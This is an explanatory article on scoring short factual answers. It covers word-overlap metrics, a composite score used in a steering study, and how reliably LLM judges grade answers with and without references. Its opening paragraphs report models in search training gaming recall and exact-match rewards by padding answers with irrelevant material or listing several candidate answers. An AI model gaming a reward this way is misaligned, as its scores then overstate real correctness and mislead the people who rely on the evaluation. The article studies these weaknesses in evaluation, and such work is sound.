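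Models learn to exploit word overlap when it is the reward in training. In *MaskSearch* (2025), a method for training models to search for information, a model rewarded for recall added a lot of irrelevant material to its answers. Another model graded its performance well below that of models trained with other rewards. A length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the model then listed several possible answers within the limit.

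*ZeroSearch* (2025), which also trains models to search, reports excessively long answers under a reward it calls exact match. A long answer would fail a true exact match, so the reward presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference. The paper switched to F1 to discourage these long answers.

Both cases come from training, where a model can learn over thousands of attempts which answers score well. Ordinary answers are less of a problem. In the human-graded sample from *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, wrong answers had an average recall of 0.23, compared with 0.85 for right ones.

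### Where fluency comes in

Neither F1 nor recall measures fluency, since both ignore word order. The treaty sentence gets its overlap from its resemblance to the reference, and a well-written wrong answer in other words would get very little. Adding a fluent explanation to an answer doesn't lower its recall, but neither does adding a list of names.

Fluency can raise the composite only through the judge's rating, and the judge may be lenient for other reasons. A rubric that gives a 3 for the right event with the wrong date would also give a 3 to a clumsy sentence. Fluency matters if the judge rates a readable wrong answer higher than an unreadable one.

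Chang and Yasin's results hint at this. They report that the unadjusted model often wrote fluent but factually irrelevant answers, which typically got a 2. The adjusted model's "77777" got a 1, which they attribute to its incoherence. But their rubric doesn't mention fluency, and it allows a 2 for small matching fragments, so the fluent answers may have got the higher grade for another reason. One grade changes the composite score by 0.1. In the treaty example, that is enough to lift the wrong sentence above "1783" if the judge gives it a 2 instead of a 1.

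## What did a study find when it graded the same answers both ways?

Chang and Yasin scored the same answers with their composite and with strict grading, which labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Of the 260 answers from their best system, 66 reached the composite's cut-off of 0.6, but 34 were correct under strict grading.

The questions come from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. People wrote each question to have a single, indisputable answer, as Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI model responses got it wrong. Chang and Yasin put 500 of these questions to Gemma-2-2B-IT and had Mistral Small 3.1 grade the answers strictly. They kept only the 260 questions whose answers Mistral graded as incorrect.

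They then tried to correct those answers with a method they call Fusion Steering. It records the model's activations while the model reads the question with the correct answer and an explanation, then shifts the activations towards that recording when the model is given only the question. Full-layer steering uses the same settings throughout the model, while segmented steering uses separate settings for the early, middle and late layers. Mistral graded the new answers strictly and also gave them the 1-to-5 grades used in the composite.

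### How many answers passed

| Measure | Unadjusted model | Full-layer steering | Segmented steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite of at least 0.6 | 9 (3.5%) | 42 (16.2%) | 66 (25.4%) |
| Token overlap of at least 0.5 | 53 (20.4%) | 97 (37.3%) | 113 (43.5%) |
| Correct under strict grading | 0 (0%) | 24 (9.2%) | 34 (13.1%) |

Nine of the unadjusted model's 260 answers reached the composite's cut-off of 0.6, although Mistral had marked all of them incorrect. With segmented steering, 66 answers reached the cut-off, but only 34 answers in total were correct under strict grading, so at least 32 of the 66 were not correct. The number would be higher if any of the 34 correct answers scored below 0.6, but Chang and Yasin report only totals for each measure, so this can't be checked.

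If the strict grades are right, the composite accepted 3.5% of the unadjusted model's wrong answers (9 of 260), at least 7.6% of those from full-layer steering (18 of 236) and at least 14.2% of those from segmented steering (32 of 226). Because these rates differ, the composite skews the comparison in favour of the steered systems. Segmented steering gained 57 answers over the unadjusted model on the composite, but only 34 under strict grading. This is probably because the tuning favoured overlap with the reference, which can rise without the answer becoming correct.

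Chang and Yasin also describe the improvement on the composite as more than sevenfold (66 divided by 9). Their own strict grading rejected all nine answers in the denominator. No such ratio can be calculated under strict grading, because the unadjusted model scores zero.

All three measures put segmented steering first, full-layer steering second and the unadjusted model last. This agreement supports the composite less than it seems to, because the study kept only questions that the unadjusted model had failed, so that model was bound to come last under strict grading. Only the order of the two kinds of steering could have come out differently, and they differ by 10 correct answers, or 3.8 percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.8 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Both systems answered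 the same questions, which may make the comparison more precise, but the totals don't show by how much. Chang and Yasin did no significance test, on the grounds that their procedure gives the same output every time, but a different sample of questions would still give different totals.

The composite rejected wrong answers much better than overlap alone did. Of the unadjusted model's answers, 53 had an overlap of at least 0.5, but averaging in the judge's grade left at least 44 of those below 0.6.

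One of the paper's examples shows how a wrong answer can get that much overlap. Asked about El Anatsui's honorary doctorate, the unadjusted model invented a multiple-choice list of Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and London, and chose London. Each option began with "University of", so the answer contained one of the two words in the reference, "Harvard University". With full-layer steering, the model named the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which is just as wrong but shares no word with the reference. Only segmented steering produced "Harvard University".

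A wrong date could also count as accurate. Wei and colleagues report that dates make up 32.8% of SimpleQA's reference answers. One of their sample questions asks when an album was certified Gold, and the reference answer is "October 23, 2018". The reply "October 12, 2018" would match two of the three words. If the judge gave that reply a 3 for being partially correct, its composite score would be 0.63, enough to count as accurate.

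### The answer "77777"

On the reality-show question whose reference answer is "7", the unadjusted model and full-layer steering both gave episode 4, while segmented steering produced "77777". Chang and Yasin suggest that the model repeated the digit because the recorded activations came from long explanations as well as from the answer, which pushed it to keep writing. The model also always chose the most probable next token, which was another 7.

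They present this as a case of high overlap and a low grade, but the overlap can be high only if the program splits numbers into digits. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens), lists Gemma-2's tokenizer as one that does. With the judge's grade of 1, the possible scores are:

| Overlap formula | Overlap, split at spaces | Composite | Overlap, split into digits | Composite |
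|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Overlap of sets | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.60 |

The paper doesn't give the formula it uses, but its results fit recall best, because recall has no limit on answer length. An answer that contains both words of a two-word reference reaches an F1 of 0.5 only if it has six words or fewer, and the limit for the overlap of word sets is four distinct words. Several of the answers printed in the paper are much longer, yet 43.5% of the answers from segmented steering had an overlap of at least 0.5. So did 20.4% of the unadjusted model's wrong answers, whereas only 3.8% of the wrong answers in the human-graded sample described earlier had an F1 that high.

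This is only an inference, since many of the unprinted answers may have been as short as "The answer is Episode 4." The code that Chang and Yasin released should show whether they used recall. If they did, their results don't directly show how a composite built on word-level F1 would behave.

The grade of 1 is also open to interpretation. Chang and Yasin say the judge gave it for incoherence. If so, the judge applied a criterion that isn't in its prompt, although their abstract lists coherence among the qualities the evaluation covers. The judge could also have given a 2, since a 7 might count as a small matching fragment.

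But "77777" is also the wrong number. A judge that read it as episode 77,777 would have good reason to call it totally wrong, however fluent the answer was. The prompt asked for a brief justification with every grade. The justification for this answer might show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't print it.

Across the full set of grades, both kinds of steering produced more answers graded 1 than the unadjusted model did, but also more graded 3, 4 or 5. Chang and Yasin again attribute the extra 1s to incoherence, but the steered errors may also have differed in content, and the grades alone can't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would have the judge grade fluent and garbled versions of the same wrong answer.

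### How reliable the strict grades are

The strict grades must be right for a comparison with the composite to show which answers the composite wrongly accepts, and Chang and Yasin had no human labels to check those grades against. Wei and colleagues checked the original version of the grading scheme by reading 300 answers, 100 from each category. They disagreed with their ChatGPT-based grader on only two, which is some evidence that the original version is reliable. They also estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, or about eight in a typical sample of 260.

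Chang and Yasin used a different model, though, and a much shorter prompt that is harsher on incomplete answers. In the original scheme, an answer that omits part of the reference but doesn't contradict it can count as not attempted. For example, someone asked to name Barack Obama's daughters might name Malia and say they aren't sure about the other. Chang and Yasin instead told the grader to mark a partial match as incorrect if it lacks key details. Some of the 260 original answers, and some of the nine that reached a composite of 0.6, may therefore have been incomplete rather than false.

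Both prompts also require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a corrected version of the benchmark, replaced this rule with a range of acceptable values for each question. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. The original grader rejected an answer of 8,333, but the revised one accepts it because the range is 8,199 to 8,365.

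Haas and colleagues had the original grader grade each answer ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the answers whose grades varied most. Correct answers with extra information were one recurring type, and steered answers often contain an explanation that the reference lacks. Chang and Yasin ran Mistral without randomness, so it should give the same answer the same grade every time, but the grade for a borderline answer would look as certain as the grade for a clear one.

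Mistakes like these seem unlikely to account for the whole gap between 66 and 34. If all 66 answers were correct, Mistral would have rejected nearly half of them. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of how well language models answer questions about statutes, found a much lower rate. Its judge agreed with human graders on 88.3% of answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct, in some cases because they were accurate but not specific enough, and accepted about 3% of those that people considered incorrect. If Mistral also rejected 15% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, the 34 would represent 40 correct answers, still far fewer than 66. This comparison is a rough guide at best, because the judge and the subject were different.

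Some of the remaining answers may have been partly right. The composite is supposed to give those some credit, but graders often disagree about which answers deserve it. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a human annotator and several language models sorted 330 answers into correct, incomplete and incorrect. The annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed 83.9% of the time when both "correct" and "incomplete" counted as a match, but 68.7% when only "correct" did. With Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that also saw the question, agreement fell from 84.4% to 54.2%.

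Partial credit is reasonable if the aim is to detect small improvements. Calling the result "accuracy" is harder to defend, because most readers will take 25.4% accuracy to mean that about a quarter of the answers were right.

### What the design leaves out

Mistral selected the questions and gave both the strict grades and the 1-to-5 grades. If it misinterpreted a reference answer, it could repeat the mistake in all three steps, and the two grades would agree even though both were wrong. *Judge's Verdict*, which compared 54 language models with human graders, found that a judge's quality doesn't depend on size alone. People would have to grade a sample of the same answers to establish how well Mistral did here.

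The study also couldn't detect any harm from steering, because it left out every question the unadjusted model had answered correctly. A method that corrected 34 wrong answers and spoiled 40 right ones would have produced the same table.

The percentages also don't measure how well a steered model would answer new questions, because the method needs the correct answer to steer the model towards it. Chang and Yasin acknowledge that such answers are often unavailable in practice. The steered systems also had five attempts at each question, compared with one for the unadjusted model, and their final answers were chosen partly for overlap with the reference.

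The composite and strict grading still scored the same answers, so the gap between them is real. But a system not tuned on word overlap would probably have fewer wrong answers above 0.6 than segmented steering did. The unadjusted model's rate of 3.5% may be a better guide for such a system, although it comes from one small model on questions chosen because it had failed them.

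## Do LLM judges reward fluent and full answers over correct ones?

Some LLM judges favour well-formatted or longer answers, but there is stronger evidence that weaker judges often give credit to wrong answers that stay on topic, especially when the prompt is lenient. How often this happens also depends on the kind of mistake.

The idea that judges reward fluency over correctness combines three separate claims:

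- Judges prefer polished text to plain text with the same content.
- Judges prefer longer or fuller text, even when the extra words add nothing.
- Judges miss factual errors in text that is otherwise good.

A judge can have one of these faults without the others. A judge with no preference for polished prose still gives the fluent Curie answer a high rating if it misses the wrong year. Another judge might detect the error but give the answer a 3 instead of a 2 because it favours polished prose.

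In 2023, the paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots, reported that LLM judges favoured long answers. *Style over Substance*, from the same year, found that graders rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Both studies used LLM judges that are now several generations old.

In most tests of polish and length, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. A composite score instead uses a rating of a single answer. Pairwise tests can show which kind of answer a judge prefers, but not how many rubric points that preference adds to a rating.

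### Do judges prefer polished text?

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown (used for headings, bold type and lists). An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose. Another 50 pairs tested length in the same way, with one answer about 2.8 times as long as the other.

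| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

A score of +0.76 means Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown in 76% to 88% of the pairs, depending on how many ties it declared. Soumik showed the pairs in both orders, so a preference for whichever answer came first can't explain the result.

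Markdown might be easier to read, which would give the judges a good reason to favour it. To check this, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose markdown in 53% of the same pairs, but the other four judges chose it in 73% to 97%.

This is good evidence that several judges favour formatting when two answers are otherwise the same. It doesn't show that formatting would outweigh a wrong date, because the two answers in each pair were equally correct. Markdown is also only one kind of polish, and a one-sentence answer to a factual question has little to format.

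Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, made even more superficial changes. They added or removed blank lines, spaces and indentation without changing any words, then checked whether four judges still gave the expected verdict. On two of the three benchmarks tested this way, the judges' average accuracy was lower for layout changes than for any other kind of change. However, each test used only about 10 answers, so one changed verdict moves a judge's accuracy by about 10 points. The changes also didn't make the text look better, so the result suggests that the judges are unstable rather than that they prefer polished text.

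The judges in that study were also more consistent when they gave yes-or-no verdicts than when they scored essays from 1 to 6. *ResearchRubrics* similarly found higher agreement with two labels than with three.

### Do judges prefer longer text?

Soumik's judges disagreed about length. Three favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. The paper's results contradict one of its own passages, which describes a preference for concise answers across all the models. All five judges also recognised when an answer was incomplete, choosing the full answer over a cut-off version of it 88% to 100% of the time in a test of 25 pairs.

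The largest study found almost no length bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between its choices on MT-Bench and the difference in length between the two answers. The highest correlation, for GPT-4o-mini, was 0.010, which accounts for about 0.01% of the variance in its verdicts.

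All five of Soumik's judges were among those 21, so the two studies give different results for the same models. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for longer answers in Soumik's test, but its correlation on MT-Bench was only 0.001. The results probably differ because Soumik kept the content the same, so the judges had little except length to compare. MT-Bench answers come from different chatbots and differ in quality, which gives a judge better reasons to choose one. Length may matter mainly when two answers are about equally good.

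The near-zero correlations don't settle the matter, for two reasons. They don't hold quality constant, so they could hide a preference for long answers if the longer answers in the sample tended to be worse. They are also surprisingly low, given that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. They think it possible that people were largely voting on length.

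Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the pairs where people had a preference. If people favoured longer answers, judges that agree with them this often should also show at least a modest correlation with length. Norman and colleagues limit the finding to the one comparison prompt they used, and say it doesn't show that the bias has disappeared.

Padding seems to sway weak judges more. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other may look more appealing. It measured how much a fixed, harmless string of padding biased their verdicts. The bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for MiniMax models.

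There is less evidence on single-answer ratings. In Chen and colleagues' study, seven judges graded individual sentences, and the correlation between sentence length and grade ranged from 0.025 to 0.114. That is a slight preference for length, though sentences vary less in length than whole answers do.

Longer answers can also score higher because they contain more correct information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 737 open questions to 15 models and scored the 11,055 answers against expert-written references. Models that wrote longer answers tended to score higher on correctness, with a rank correlation between length and correctness of 0.78 across models but only 0.21 across individual answers. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to stronger models writing more and getting credit for the extra correct content. That is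 plausible, but the study didn't lengthen answers while keeping their content fixed, so it can't rule out some reward for length itself.

### Does a relevant answer tend to be correct?

Manrique and colleagues also scored how directly each answer addressed the question, separately from whether it was correct. The correctness score, averaged over two judges, measured how closely each answer matched the reference, with three quarters of the weight on factual claims and one quarter on similarity in meaning.

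The 15 models averaged between 0.73 and 0.82 for relevance, but none averaged above 0.451 for correctness. Across all 11,055 answers, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.08, so an answer's relevance score barely predicted its correctness score. Across the 15 model averages, the correlation was −0.46, but with so few models that could be chance (p = 0.08).

These figures don't show that judges mistake relevance for correctness. The relevance score ignores correctness by design, so a low correlation is unsurprising. The danger is in combining the two, as rubrics that give one grade for correctness, relevance and completeness do. The last column below is an equal-weight average that Manrique and colleagues did not calculate:

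| Model | Relevance | Correctness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.792 | 0.451 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.824 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.745 | 0.389 | 0.567 |
| Nova Lite 1.0 | 0.811 | 0.309 | 0.560 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.732 | 0.354 | 0.543 |

Nova Lite had the lowest correctness of all 15 models, yet it ranks above Kimi K2.5. Qwen2.5 72B also ranks above GLM 5.2 despite being less correct. This can happen even if the judges make no mistakes, because the rubric gives credit for relevance.

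### Do judges miss errors in otherwise good answers?

The most direct test used LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, whose standard judge is GPT-4o-mini. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) generated deliberately wrong but on-topic answers to each of the benchmark's 1,540 questions. GPT-4o-mini graded them against the reference answers, with the settings and prompts that published evaluations use. It accepted 62.81% of the vague answers, which identified the right topic but missed every specific detail. It accepted only about 11% of the answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date.

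The difference between those rates can distort a comparison. Suppose a memory system answers half the questions correctly and the judge accepts all of those answers. If the other half are vague, the system scores about 81%. If they contain specific errors, it scores about 56%. When a system doesn't have the answer, a vague response therefore scores higher on average than a guess, unless the guess has at least a 58% chance of being right.

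The audit also found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's reference answers, or 6.4%. One reference names a "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. Such errors affect too few questions to explain why the judge passed nearly two thirds of the vague answers.

The judge's prompt may explain more. The one Yan and colleagues used with GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo includes the instruction "Be generous", like the lenient prompts described earlier, and tells the judge to count an answer as correct if it "touches on the same topic/date as the gold". A vague answer meets that test, so a judge that accepts one is following its instructions.

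An answer with the wrong date but the right topic arguably meets the test too, yet GPT-4o-mini rejected most such answers. It seems to have partly applied its own standard for wrong answers. The audit's prompt may have been worded differently from Yan and colleagues', and the published figures don't separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

### Tracking damage in four steps

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether ratings fall as an answer gets worse. They had a language model paraphrase the paragraph-length reference answers to 100 questions. They then made four increasingly inaccurate versions of each answer by changing dates, names and other details while keeping the text fluent. Six open-weight judges (models anyone can download) rated the resulting 500 answers and were shown the reference for each.

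Gharsallah and colleagues compared these judges with programs that split an answer into claims and check each one against the reference. A perfect score is −1 for both Pearson correlation and Kendall's tau. Pearson correlation is closest to −1 when ratings fall by an equal amount at each step. Kendall's tau depends only on order, so it is closest to −1 when the more damaged of two answers gets the lower rating.

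| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Six LLM judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Claim-by-claim checking, three versions | −0.82 to −0.87 | −0.94 to −0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as a judge | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B splitting claims for a separate checker | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Claim-by-claim checking tracked the damage more closely than the judges' scores did. The comparison isn't entirely even, because one version of the checking used GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't among the judges. But Llama 3.3 70B was used both ways, and it too did better when it only had to split up the claims, which suggests that the method matters as well as the model.

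The correlations don't show how many damaged answers the judges would have accepted. A judge that gave full marks to the undamaged answer and zero to all four damaged ones would never miss an error, but its Pearson correlation would be only −0.71, within the range of the six judges. A lenient judge and a very strict one can therefore have similar Pearson correlations. The strict judge's Kendall's tau would be about −0.63 with the usual adjustment for ties. All six judges did better than that, so they must have distinguished between at least some levels of damage.

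Some of the damaged answers also still answered the question. In one example, the question is who the United States won its independence from. The first altered version changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776 but still says the colonies left British rule. Only the most damaged version changes "British" to "Spanish". A judge could reasonably treat the earlier versions as correct answers with mistakes in background details.

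The experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper, and the largest judge had 70 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the best current models. The same limit applies to FBI, a 2024 benchmark that also planted errors in good answers. Gharsallah and colleagues report that its judges missed, on average, more than half of the resulting drops in quality.

### Small edits that change a claim

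Chen and colleagues tested judges with edits that shouldn't change a verdict and edits that should. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. A harmless edit might change the formatting or the order of the clauses, while a meaningful one might turn a claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" into one about all basins. Three people checked which edits changed the claim's meaning.

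On average, seven LLM judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict most often in response to meaningful edits, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout least often, at 9.3%. Judges changed their verdicts after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but after only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge, such as "may".

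Part of this gap follows from the method. Chen and colleagues asked for graded scores, then chose each judge's cut-offs so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. Less cautious cut-offs would have caught more of the meaningful changes but also produced more false alarms. The high steadiness is therefore partly a result of the chosen cut-offs, and the useful finding is how few meaningful changes the judges detected with them.

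The edits also differ from the errors that matter most in factual question answering, because removing "may" makes a claim too strong, while replacing 1911 with 1903 makes it false. GPT-4o-mini's results on LoCoMo suggest that a wrong date is much easier to spot when the judge has the reference. Leaving aside how much the reference contributes, overstated claims are probably harder to spot than wrong dates.

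### How do newer judges compare?

Judges have improved a great deal at recognising correct answers, though not all of them equally. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges on JudgeBench, which contains 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness. They also measured agreement with people's preferences on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Agreement on JudgeBench | Agreement on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
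| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 83.2% |

These judges look about equally good on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where guessing would be right about half the time, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did only moderately better than guessing, while the two best judges were nearly always right. A judge can therefore agree well with people's preferences and still be poor at telling which answer is correct. But judges on JudgeBench choose between two answers, so even a score of 96% doesn't show how often a judge would accept a wrong answer presented alone.

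Newer judges also tend to be stricter than people. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the faster and cheaper models of their families. All three gave lower average ratings than people did on six of seven collections of human-rated essays, dialogues and other text. This may be because the judges didn't know the raters' unwritten conventions.

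Manrique and colleagues saw the same tendency when they used GPT-5.4 to rate legal answers from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged 2.32, compared with 2.85 from a team led by a legal expert. It rated 8.8% of the answers as useful to a lawyer, compared with 41.8% for the team.

A low average doesn't prove that a judge catches errors, since the judge may be marking down correct answers. But Manrique and colleagues also report that when GPT-5.4 gave a 5, the human team did too in 90% of cases. This judge's high ratings were usually deserved, at least with a rubric that split each reference into separate ideas to be checked one by one. Results in law are mixed, however. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave language models a Polish legal exam and found that LLM judges' grades often differed from the official examiners'.

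Rao and Callison-Burch also tested yes-or-no checks on students' chemistry answers, which are closer to factual question answering. The three judges agreed with teaching assistants on 76% to 79% of these checks. Adding a second judge may not help as much as it appears to, because judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Researchers compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. Here "wrong" means different from the human label, which is itself an opinion for essays and dialogues.

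### Which of the three claims holds up?

The best-supported problem is that judges miss errors, but this applies mainly to small or cheap judges and to prompts that reward staying on topic. The evidence is much weaker for judges such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which almost always picked the correct answer from a pair. There is good evidence that four of the five judges Soumik tested prefer markdown, though only between equally correct answers. How much judges prefer longer answers varies by model, and this preference probably matters little when one answer is clearly better.

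Chang and Yasin's judge, Mistral Small 3.1, is one of the smaller models. It ranked fourth of the six judges that Gharsallah and colleagues tested on putting damaged answers in order, with a Kendall's tau of −0.76. Chen and colleagues tested its successor, Mistral Small 3.2, which detected 30.9% of the edits that changed a claim. Neither study used Chang and Yasin's rubric or questions with two-word answers, so these figures can't be converted into a false acceptance rate for their composite. They suggest that this judge is likely to miss some errors, whether or not the answer is fluent.

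## Does it help to show the judge the correct answer?

Showing the judge the correct answer helps, especially for short factual questions. A judge that sees a correct reference answer accepts far fewer wrong answers than one that relies on its own knowledge. F1 requires a reference answer, so anyone who uses the composite already has one to put in the judge's prompt, as Chang and Yasin did. Studies of reference-free judges therefore understate how reliable the judge's half of the composite can be.

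Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured the difference directly. They used 755 questions about solar cells, such as the median of a measurement across a group of devices, and computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems built on the same small model wrote answers of two to five sentences, and 20.4% of the answers were right. Three judges then graded all 4,530 answers with and without the reference:

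| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, with reference | Wrong answers accepted, without | Right answers rejected, with reference | Right answers rejected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 45.7% | 16.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 58.0% | 7.3% | 22.4% |

Giving Opus the passages the systems had retrieved, instead of the reference answer, barely helped, because eight passages aren't enough to check a statistic drawn from hundreds of papers. Its judgments still gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, because the roughly 320 wrong answers it accepted nearly cancelled out the roughly 310 right ones it rejected.

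Errors like these don't always cancel out. One of the six systems answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time. Without the reference, both Qwen judges ranked it first, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of its wrong answers. Opus had more trouble with the best system, which queried the database, accepting 46.6% of its wrong answers without the reference but only 0.8% with it.

The reference helped most on these questions. No model could know most of the statistics from memory, and the judges that saw the reference also saw how close a number had to be to count as correct. But without the reference, Opus also did badly on simpler questions, accepting 35.0% of wrong answers when the correct answer was a single figure from one paper. Systems often gave a figure from the right paper but for a different device, which looks plausible to a judge that doesn't know the answer.

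### Why a judge needs the answer

Without a reference, a judge has to work out the answer itself, and it grades badly when it can't. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. People graded 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models also served as judges, so the researchers could compare how well each one graded questions it had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human graders as Cohen's kappa:

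| Judge | No reference, judge had been right | No reference, judge had been wrong | Human reference, judge had been right | Human reference, judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

On questions the judges had got wrong, they agreed with people little better than chance until they saw a human-written reference. Having GPT-4o write its own reference first didn't help; its agreement on those questions was 0.13. Some of these figures are imprecise (the 0.81 is plus or minus 0.13), but all five judges show the same pattern.

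A good reference can also matter more than a good judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could grade better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one. An earlier paper, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), reported that models could use the reference to judge an answer accurately even when they had answered the question incorrectly themselves.

Both papers used old models as judges, and newer models can answer more questions without being shown the correct answer. The results for Opus 5.5 suggest that the problem remains, but on harder questions.

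Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and also found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human labels on a subset of the answers. The 85% is the most extreme result, so it doesn't show how often a reference usually changes a verdict.

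Lenient scoring also makes ratings less informative. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed from run to run. If a composite used ratings like these, word overlap would largely determine the ranking.

### Wrong answers that still get through

Weak judges accept many wrong answers even with a correct reference in front of them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges on four sets of short factual questions, using the grading prompt that OpenAI published with SimpleQA. Some of the answers were full sentences stating something plausible but wrong. In other tests, the researchers swapped the correct reference for a false one and checked whether the judge accepted an answer that matched it, as the prompt required. The table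 shows how often seven of the judges accepted each kind of answer on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google:

| Judge | Plausible wrong answer, correct reference | Answer matching a plausible false reference | Answer matching an unrelated false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.6% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 2.0% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
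| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.5% | 96.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.5% | 99.3% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1% | 99.5% | 57.4% |

When shown a correct reference answer, GPT-5 and GPT-4o accepted about one wrong answer in 100, while Llama 3.1 8B accepted more than one in three. On school science questions, Llama accepted 53.5% of the wrong answers. A few of the wrong answers are debatable, such as the claim that Iceland is made up of glaciers, where the reference says volcanoes. But the researchers kept only wrong answers that all 13 judges had rejected when asked about them separately.

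This may help explain why the judge in the FAIR-RAG experiments, an older Llama model of the same size, passed so many of ReAct's answers even though its prompt included the acceptable answers.

A composite usually takes a graded rating, not a yes-or-no verdict. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested both on short factual answers with a recent model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a scale from 0 to 1, wrong answers averaged 0.071 when the judge graded on five levels and 0.027 when it gave yes-or-no verdicts. An average of 0.071 means that at most 28% of the wrong answers scored 0.25 or more. A graded scale therefore gives wrong answers some extra credit, but not much when the judge is good and has the reference.

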